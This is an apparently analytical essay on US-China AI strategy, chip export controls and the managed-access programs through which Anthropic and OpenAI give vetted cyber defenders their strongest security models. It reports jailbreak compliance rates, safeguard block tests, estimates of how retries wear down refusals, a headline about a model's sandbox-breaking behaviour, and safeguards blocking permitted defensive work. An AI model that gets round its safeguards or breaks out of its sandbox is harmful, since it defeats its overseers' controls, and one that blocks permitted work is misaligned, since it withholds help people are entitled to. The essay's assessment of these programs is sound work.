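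RAND's later work doesn't commit the organization to an entente. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) offers six archetypal strategies to help American officials think about the choice. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a plan for the United States to avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI, whatever course the technology takes. The plan expressly does not aim to win the AI race or to slow it.

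Similar proposals were already circulating when Amodei wrote. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (July 2024) argued that the United States and its democratic allies could lead in AI and use that lead to advance security and prosperity. He modeled his proposal on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Amodei mentions the same precedent for the entente's offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support its strategy.

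Leopold Aschenbrenner published the longest version a month before O'Keefe's. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people until the company fired him in April 2024. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that human-level AI would automate AI research and soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Superintelligence would then speed up every kind of military research at once, so even a lead of months could be overwhelming. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with better technology destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost few soldiers.

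Aschenbrenner worried more than Amodei about theft. He thought China could compete in computing power and could steal the rest because American laboratories guarded their secrets badly, which would leave the United States with little or no lead. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted his prediction that the laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

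The two men differ most on who should run the project. In chapter summaries on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's site (2024), Aschenbrenner wrote that "no startup can handle superintelligence" and predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. Amodei, whose own company was then a startup, asks for close cooperation between private companies and democratic governments. Events so far have been closer to what Amodei proposed. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the forecasts, Dubach found that commercial deals and looser export controls had departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. The looser controls work against both proposals, though, because both rely on keeping chips from China.

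Aschenbrenner and Amodei are closer on military use. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to become America's most important national defense project, and Amodei also wants military superiority. They differ more on what to offer rivals. Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States was clearly winning, then promise China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and no interference in their affairs. In return, they would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI. Amodei's offer doesn't include a promise of noninterference. Autocrats would probably find Aschenbrenner's terms easier to accept, but those terms would leave their people living under autocracy.

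### What the lead is for

*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 survey of the dangers of powerful AI, gives the lead a second purpose, which is to buy time for safety. He thinks stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable because autocracies would continue if democracies held back. But he argues that democracies could delay the autocracies for a few years by denying them chips, and use that time to build AI more carefully, as long as they stayed comfortably ahead.

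Aschenbrenner had also argued that a healthy lead would be decisive for safety, and the idea resembles the "plan C" that Buterin criticizes. Buterin fears that careful developers would race one another. To prevent this, Amodei would put all companies in democratic countries under a common legal framework of industry standards and regulation. By September 2026 he was also calling on the industry to pace its progress.

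The two purposes compete. If the coalition is 18 months ahead and uses 12 of those months for testing, it has only 6 months of military advantage left. Amodei acknowledges this in his condition about staying comfortably ahead, but he doesn't say how much of their lead democracies could safely use for testing.

The 2026 essay is also harder on autocracies. Amodei wants democracies to "match and outclass" them militarily, and wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to disrupt and degrade them from the inside. He lists five defenses against the misuse of AI to seize power: denying China chips, arming democracies, limiting what democracies may do with AI at home, creating an international taboo against AI-enabled repression, and watching AI companies closely. The list doesn't include an offer to share benefits with rivals. He also raises the possibility that autocracy becomes an unacceptable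 form of government once powerful AI exists. An autocratic government that took this seriously would have little reason to believe in a bargain that let it survive.

### Two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, turned the strategy into requests to American policymakers. Its *2028* (2026) describes two ways the competition between the United States and China could stand in 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies.

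In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. If an American company releases a model with a striking new ability in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI and repair their computer systems. Their advantage deters aggression and gives them leverage in talks with China. It also attracts allies, and the larger market for American AI strengthens the lead.

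In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China gains more from AI than the United States does because its government and industry adopt it faster. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI across much of the developing world, and Chinese military hackers break into critical infrastructure in most countries. The comparison shows why Anthropic thinks having the best model is not enough to win. It lists four fronts of competition: how capable a country's models are, how well it uses them at home, how widely it sells them abroad, and whether it stays politically stable while AI changes its economy. Anthropic considers model capability the most important.

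Anthropic presents two scenarios in which the outcome depends closely on American policy. China falls behind if Washington acts and keeps up if it doesn't. A reader might want a third scenario, in which Washington does everything Anthropic asks and Chinese developers still keep up.

The company also argues that a close race would make AI less safe, since developers under pressure would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It cites evidence that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites tests by the American government in which one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's restrictions), compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers take fewer precautions.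 They don't show that a larger American lead would make Chinese developers more cautious, or that American companies would use it to slow down.

### How chip controls are supposed to produce a lead

Developers train and run AI models on large numbers of specialized chips, whose combined computing power the industry calls compute. American companies design the best chips, and firms in a few allied countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, provide much of the technology for making them. Export controls forbid selling Chinese buyers the most advanced chips and much of the equipment for making them.

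China can't easily make its own substitutes. According to Anthropic, Chinese chipmakers lack extreme ultraviolet technology, which prints the finest circuits, and can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

A developer with less compute trains weaker models, because performance improves fairly predictably as compute increases. It also runs fewer experiments, so it finds fewer ways to get more out of its chips. This second effect grows as AI systems take over more of the research, since those systems need chips too. Anthropic concludes that a lead in compute turns into a lead in algorithms, and then into a lasting lead in AI.

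A lead in compute can be roughly converted into a lead in time. Anthropic cites a study that estimates America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. Suppose, for illustration, that both countries quadruple their compute every year and that a model's ability depends on compute alone. China would then reach America's present level after t years, where 4^t = 11. This gives about 1.7 years, or 21 months, which is within the range of Anthropic's first scenario.

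The same compute ratio gives a shorter lead if both sides grow faster. With tenfold growth a year, 11 times the compute is a lead of only about 12 months. To keep the same lead, the coalition would need a larger ratio.

The lead also shrinks when developers copy stronger models through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls it a "distillation attack" when a developer does it to someone else's model without permission, and accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. If distillation let a Chinese developer match an American model with a quarter of the compute, the 21-month lead in the example would shrink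 to about 9 months.

Chinese developers also get around the chip controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced chips to China. According to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. The controls don't prohibit this because they cover chip sales, not remote access to chips.

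Anthropic calls the controls incredibly successful, yet it also says that Chinese models are close behind American ones. It attributes this to Chinese talent, evasion and distillation. That may be right, but it makes the controls' success hard to test, since Anthropic could credit the controls if the gap grew and blame the loopholes if it shrank. Its best evidence comes from executives of Chinese AI companies, who name the shortage of chips as a main constraint. But they would also like to buy American chips, so they have some reason to exaggerate.

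### Three policies and one awkward fit

Anthropic first proposes closing the gaps in export controls. It wants more money for enforcement against smuggling, limits on Chinese use of foreign data centers, and tighter rules on chip-making equipment and its maintenance. It expects these measures to also hinder distillation, because a developer still needs a fair amount of compute to train on the outputs it has copied from another model.

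The second policy is to act against distillation attacks. Congress could make clear that they are illegal, and American laboratories could share information about suspicious accounts with each other and with the government. A developer can't simply block distillation, because it has to show its model's answers to paying customers, some of whom may be collecting them.

Third, Anthropic wants the government to promote the export of American AI, both chips and models. Countries that build on American systems now would be less likely to buy Chinese ones later. This is a commercial form of Amodei's carrot, and it would benefit Anthropic, which sells American AI.

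The third policy can undermine the first. A Chinese company might rent computing time in any data center that America equips abroad, so the exporter has to know who the customers are. Amodei also worries that the governments of undemocratic countries hosting large data centers could seize the machines and use the AI for themselves. He considers this a smaller risk than China's own AI industry.

The coalition that has formed already faces this problem. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* describes Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains for AI, and reports that Israel and Qatar joined it within 48 hours of each other in January. Qatar is a monarchy, but supply chains depend on whichever countries have the money, energy or factories, so a coalition that wants to secure them will find it difficult to admit only democracies.

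The entente has practical reasons to want many members. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that no single democracy, even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a coalition could pool land, electricity, capital and supply chains. In its financial model, a one-year delay costs an American data center more than a doubling of its electricity price does, and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on its servers. A partner that can connect a data center to the grid a year sooner may therefore be worth more than one that offers cheap power.

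### A defender with a side

Drexler wanted neutral security services, but in the entente the defender is one of the rivals, and its defense includes the power to attack. A relay that protects a generator from damage threatens nobody, but a coalition with unbeatable drones could use them for conquest as well as protection, and its adversaries would have to trust it not to attack.

Drexler also wanted widespread preparation to prevent any single actor from gaining what he and Bostrom call a superpower. The entente seeks something close to a superpower for the coalition, at least temporarily.

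Amodei accepts this because he doesn't think a purely defensive alternative would work. Drones can stop drones, and better cyber defense can stop better hacking, but only if the defender's AI is about as good as the attacker's. He compares a country without such AI to mice at war with humans. Nuclear weapons might not protect it either, because powerful AI might find the submarines that carry them or blind the satellites that detect a launch. And if the takeover came through surveillance and propaganda, there might never be a clear moment to retaliate.

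This is a strong argument for matching a rival, but not for superiority. Amodei gives two reasons to go further. First, he says AI can help build better AI, so a small lead may grow until nobody can catch up. If so, a balance between equals may not last, and he would rather have democracies pull ahead than China. Second, he fears that a stable balance would leave several powers free to repress their own people with AI, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This second reason concerns the freedom of people in other countries more than the coalition's own safety, so it takes the entente well beyond defense.

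Amodei also expects less from protective technology than Buterin does. He supports air purification, far-UVC light and rapid vaccines, but thinks a pathogen would usually spread faster than people could organize a response. Until that changes, he would rely mainly on keeping dangerous abilities away from attackers. He is more hopeful about cyber defense, which he thinks might keep up with attacks if people invest in it properly.

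A coalition could still use Drexler's idea of impartial services by offering them in trade. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on using AI's benefits as an inducement, suggests that the United States could give competitor states narrow AI models that mainly help defenders, in exchange for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk work. Such models would make a rival safer without making it much more dangerous. The coalition would still decide who gets them.

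Many of the most useful models can be used for both attack and defense. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners so that they could repair their own software. The model can find vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could exploit, and combine them into a working attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. An American government with early access could do the same to China.

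## Developers' programs that give cyber defenders first access

When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, it followed a practice that OpenAI had begun two months earlier, usually called managed access. When a developer finds in testing that a new model can discover vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks, it withholds the model from the public or releases it with those abilities blocked. It then gives the full model, or a version with fewer restrictions, to vetted defenders, who search their own software for flaws and write patches to fix them. As patches spread and safeguards improve, the developer gives more people access.

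The programs are a small version of the early deployment that Drexler wanted, but with much less time. The defenders' head start, the time between when they first use an AI capability and when attackers can get it, depends partly on companies that never agreed to delay their releases. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

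### Why developers choose an order of access

Attackers and defenders can both use a tool that finds flaws, and they may ask it for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code". A developer therefore can't sort its users by their requests, but it can check who they are and decide who gets the model first. Buterin dislikes this kind of discrimination between users.

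*Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had set out a theory for such decisions. It calls the idea "differential access" and gives developers three options. They can promote access to a capability, so that as many defenders as possible adopt it. They can manage access, with more verification for riskier uses. Or they can deny access by default and make exceptions for a few trusted defenders. The choice depends on how much harm the capability could do in the wrong hands. A tool that explains security alerts is a good candidate for promotion, while access to one that writes working attacks should be managed or denied.

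The right option also changes over time. If only one company has a dangerous capability, denying it to the public keeps it from attackers. Once a published model has the same capability, attackers can use that model instead, and denial mostly hurts the defenders who follow the rules. A developer therefore has to keep assessing its competitors' capabilities as well as its own model's.

### Project Glasswing

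Anthropic initially denied Mythos Preview to all but selected organizations, announcing in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on April 7, 2026, that it would not make the model generally available. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or at most about $2 million per organization on average, and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

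The company justified the restriction with examples of software flaws. One was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and people had overlooked it for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers had already fixed both. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. After a patch comes out, Anthropic can publish the details, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company had them in April.

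Anthropic also had a commercial interest in describing its product as too powerful to release, so outside evidence matters. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of its ranges from start to finish. The Indian Express' *Why, after warning over Mythos risk, Anthropic has launched a version* adds that the model solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level challenges, far more than earlier models.

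The ranges are the better guide to danger, because a long attack fails if any necessary step fails. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete a 20-step attack only about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20). At 99 percent per step, it will succeed about 82 percent of the time. A small gain in reliability can turn a model that rarely finishes an attack into one that usually does. A simulation is easier to attack than a real company, where staff may notice the intruder and respond, but the results support Anthropic's claim that the model had passed an important threshold.

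They also suggest that other developers would cross it soon. On May 7, a month after Glasswing's launch, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, with Mythos narrowly ahead on one major test. OpenAI gave the version with the fewest restrictions only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. If it had given that version to everyone, Glasswing's partners would have had a very short head start, whatever Anthropic did.

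### From 50 organizations to a public release

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many were in industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. The company chose organizations whose software would be catastrophic to lose, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access.

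Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) describes the safeguards that allowed the release. Classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk, look for dangerous work in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and a weaker model answers if they detect it. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no jailbreak that worked against the safeguards in general.

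The safeguards may have been nearly ready on June 2, but a week is a short time to go from not having them to relying on them for a public release. Outsiders had little chance to examine the decision, because the same company judged both that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release and when its successor was safe enough.

Defenders had reasons to want a quick release. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability "barely moves the needle" for the industry when only 200 organizations have it. Fable 5 gave everyone the same underlying model as those 200 organizations, but the organizations received it as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. A hospital's programmer who asked Fable 5 for certain kinds of security work would get an answer from the weaker model.

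The US government could also overrule the company. After the June release, it issued an export control directive that suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access evidently returned, because Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to more customers by August 21.

The August offer gave customers a model's results without letting them instruct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting people instruct a model directly. Customers of Claude Security, the company's scanning product, instead select code they own, which Mythos 5 examines in the background. They receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, which a person must approve, and they have no way to ask the model for an attack. In Drexler's terms, Anthropic was providing an agent's work as a service.

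This arrangement gives many more defenders access with less vetting of each, but some risk remains because a description of an unpatched flaw helps an attacker even without working attack code. The product therefore has to limit people to scanning code they own. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits to organizations that help secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

### The Cyber Verification Program

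On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate program that had given security teams fewer restrictions on its less capable models. The combined Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. These are the main rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Tier | What it permits | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
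| Red Team Access | Authorized simulated attacks and the development of tools for them | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized high-risk testing of critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Members of all three tiers can use the same Mythos models, but the safeguards differ by tier. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

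The safeguards make a large difference. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multistage cyber operations five times each. Without membership, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other 4 succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The Defense tier is meant to exclude this kind of work, so the 46 blocks mostly show that the tiers work as designed. They don't measure how often Defense members are blocked while doing permitted work, which Anthropic admits still happens.

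An individual who applies for Defense Access provides a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must also protect their accounts, because anyone who steals a member's login gets that member's permissions. They must replace the keys that connect their programs to the model at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow these long-lived keys, and members will need a login method that resists phishing. Red Team applicants must show evidence of their work, run background checks on staff and confirm that someone with authority over a system has approved each test in advance.

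Members usually have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. This creates a new risk, because records of a company's unpatched flaws are valuable to a thief. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud systems they control, and it already exempts some organizations from the requirement.

The US government takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access, but Anthropic's phrase for this role, "in collaboration with", doesn't make clear whether officials can veto an applicant. Applicants must show that they have authority to test systems of this importance, and list the work they can't do under Red Team Access. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier, according to the Singaporean news service CNA. Operating a power grid isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure companies to need only the Defense tier.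 A foreign company that wants the fewest restrictions must pass a review that includes the US government, which fits Amodei's entente better than Buterin's d/acc.

Anthropic loosened the safeguards on its public model again in November. Fable is still open to everyone and Mythos is still available by application, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) that the model reads, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview. In early testing, the safeguards on Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than those on the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the requests that are no longer blocked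 were harmless.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model on February 5, 2026. People who verified their identity would face fewer obstacles when using the model for security work, and selected teams could apply for still fewer restrictions. The company also set aside $10 million in credits for defenders.

In April, a week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI announced that it would expand its trusted access program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) can be read as a reply to Anthropic, although it doesn't name the company. OpenAI wrote that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it could gradually automate. Automated identity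 checks scale much better than a list of partners, but they don't establish what a person intends.

Along with the expansion, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer requests and to analyze programs without their source code. It gave this model only to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. Both developers therefore kept their least restricted models for a small group, and they differed mainly in how many people they let into the lower tiers.

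By June, OpenAI was using the name Daybreak for its work with defenders. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) described a partner program that let security companies put GPT-5.5 into the products they sell. Previously, most approved organizations had used the models only on systems they owned or had permission to test. OpenAI also said it had partnerships with eight governments or groups of institutions, including those of Japan, Germany and the European Union.

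These programs give developers influence over the whole cybersecurity industry, because a security company with early access can sell something its competitors can't. For this reason, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) called selective access a new center of power. Selective access also lets a developer make money from a model it has judged too risky to sell openly.

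On August 10, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI argued that attackers would increasingly use AI at great speed and scale, so trusted defenders everywhere needed the strongest models first. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for finding flaws, reviewing code and analyzing malicious software. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber, for authorized testing that involves working attacks.

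Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described Blue as access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. Removing those guardrails makes almost no difference for the most sensitive work. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports an internal OpenAI test with requests for advanced offensive tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of the requests with its standard safeguards and 2 percent through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent. Blue's result is probably so low because OpenAI also trains the model itself to refuse, and that training remains without the system-level guardrails.

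OpenAI, like Anthropic, therefore mainly distinguishes between finding a flaw and building an attack that uses it. Defenders sometimes need to build attacks too, because a team with 500 reported flaws and time to fix 50 wants to know which ones an attacker could actually exploit. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that some researchers consider Blue's limits a handicap against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

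OpenAI has also tightened its checks on who is using an account. Individual members of Trusted Access must pass an identity check that includes a government document. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that from September 1 they would also have to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, which is much harder to steal than a password. Members who don't comply keep their ordinary ChatGPT accounts but lose the special access.

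### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ranks dangerous capabilities under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in which "Critical" is a level above "High". Under this policy, a model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks of every severity against many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target, given only a general goal.

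In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached this level. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had, making Astra the first model the company placed there. The framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release, because a model that can attack well-protected systems could do harm inside the company testing it.

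OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. As with Fable, the public version had the model's general abilities, with protections against harmful cyber work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced security features. OpenAI planned to offer these more widely later through Daybreak Blue.

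Astra's public release depends on how well its protections hold. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* reports that in tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 36 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's monitoring should detect repeated ones. Even so, a developer can't rely on refusals alone and has to watch accounts as well.

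In November, OpenAI introduced another specialized model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding and confirming exploitable flaws within limits that researchers set. According to the Vanguard USA, it went first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, and OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Most defenders therefore once again couldn't use the best defensive model. OpenAI has tried to reduce the cost for those who qualify. Its *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, a hundred times what the company offered in February.

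### Giving away repairs and tools

Google's first programs avoided much of the vetting problem by keeping the AI inside the company and sharing the results. In 2024, its AI unit, DeepMind, and its vulnerability research team, Project Zero, announced Big Sleep, an agent that searches software for unknown flaws. One of the first flaws it found was in SQLite, a database that runs on most phones, and the developers fixed it before the faulty code reached an official release.

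Google followed this in October 2025 with CodeMender, which repairs flaws like those Big Sleep finds. It looks for the cause of a flaw, writes a patch and tests whether the patch breaks anything else. It can also rewrite older code to remove a whole class of weaknesses. When Google announced it, human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to the software's maintainers. Maintainers could benefit without proving anything to Google, but Google decided which projects to work on.

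DARPA, the US military's research agency, took a more open approach with the AI Cyber Challenge, a public contest that ran from 2023 to 2025 and had a first prize of $4 million. Teams built automated systems to find and patch flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source programs. A good patch earned more points than finding a flaw, which encouraged teams to work on patching, the slower of the two tasks. A group led by researchers at Georgia Tech won the final in August 2025.

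DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems as open-source software, so nobody has to pass a background check to use one. In the terms of *Asymmetry by Design*, DARPA promoted access, while Anthropic and OpenAI managed it. Attackers can also download the systems and could adapt the parts that find flaws. The teams built their systems around language models, many of which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied for the contest. DARPA could publish the programs that organize the search and test the patches, but not the companies' models. A small utility can run the winning system without asking permission, but how well it works depends on which model the utility can get.

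## Whether a head start for defenders makes software safer

A utility that gets access to a good model still has to fix the flaws the model finds. When it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months. The value of a head start therefore depends on how much of this work defenders can finish before attackers have similar models.

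### From a flaw to an installed fix

Protecting users from a software flaw takes five steps. Someone finds a possible flaw, verifies that it is real and reports it to the software's maintainers. They then write a patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install that patch.

Suppose a model finds a flaw in a hospital's scheduling software on day 1. A reviewer confirms it on day 20, and the developer gets the report on day 25. The developer releases a patch on day 45, but the hospital doesn't install it until day 135. If attackers get an equally good model on day 120, they have 15 days to use the flaw. Finding the flaw faster would have gotten the patch installed at most a day sooner.

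When there are thousands of flaws, the slowest step limits how many get fixed. If a model finds 1,000 real flaws a week, reviewers confirm 200 and maintainers patch 50, then after 26 weeks maintainers will have patched 1,300 of the 26,000 flaws found. They would still have patched only 1,300 if the model had found twice as many.

Fixing only some of a program's flaws also helps less than it seems to, because an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws and an attacker has a 30 percent chance of finding each one. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is 97 percent. It falls to 83 percent after the developer fixes five flaws, and to 30 percent only after the developer fixes nine. Defenders can do better by starting with the flaws that are easiest to find, but most of the protection still comes from the later fixes.

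### How long the head start lasts

Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. With that lag, attackers could expect to download a model comparable to Mythos Preview between early August and early November, counting from Glasswing's launch on April 7. Some partners had a slightly longer head start because they had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the launch. The organizations that joined on June 2 had a head start of two to five months.

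The estimate of four to seven months could be too short for some kinds of attack. Kimi K3's low score on ExploitBench suggests that open-weight models may take longer to catch up at building attacks than at finding flaws. But attackers don't always need a model as strong as the defenders'. Anthropic wrote in May that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. A government might also have a strong model that it hasn't released. The estimate is therefore a reasonable guess for ordinary criminals but probably too long for the best-equipped attackers.

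Every stronger model gives its first users a new head start. This helps them find flaws, but it doesn't shorten the three months a hospital might take to install a patch.

### What Glasswing's partners reported

The evidence on Glasswing comes from a survey of partners that Anthropic published in October 2026 and from Anthropic's record of its own scanning of open-source software. The two sources cover different software and count different things.

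In the survey, partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), the data came from only 33 organizations, and over 9,300 patches had come out. If each patch fixed one flaw, partners had patched about 7 percent of what they found. The patch count may include some from Anthropic's open-source work, but that program had produced only 629 known patches by November, so excluding them would hardly change the share.

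The seven percent figure could understate how many flaws have been fixed, since one patch can fix several flaws and a company can repair its own servers without releasing a patch. It could also overstate how well customers are protected, because they may not have installed the patches. Nobody outside the companies can check either possibility. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the public record leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software.

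CNA reported that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the survey covered a limited number of partners. About 200 organizations had joined by June, roughly six times the 33 that supplied data. The estimate holds only if the others found nearly as many flaws each, on average. Those 33 might have been the largest or most active partners, in which case five times is too high.

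The process has worked well for two partners. Anthropic reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers.

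Both companies control most of the five steps. Mozilla maintains Firefox and can send updates to people's browsers, while Cloudflare can install a fix on its own servers without waiting for customers. But the Cloudflare figure counts bugs found, so it doesn't show how quickly the company fixed them.

Control over the code may matter more than having the best model. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its scanning product, Claude Security, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, without having to coordinate with volunteers.

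### What Anthropic found in open-source software

The open-source record is much more detailed. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with totals for each step and a ledger with an entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. These were the counts on November 2:

| Stage | Findings | What Anthropic counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
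| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real bugs, including known ones and ones maintainers won't fix |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review and 3,225 without it |
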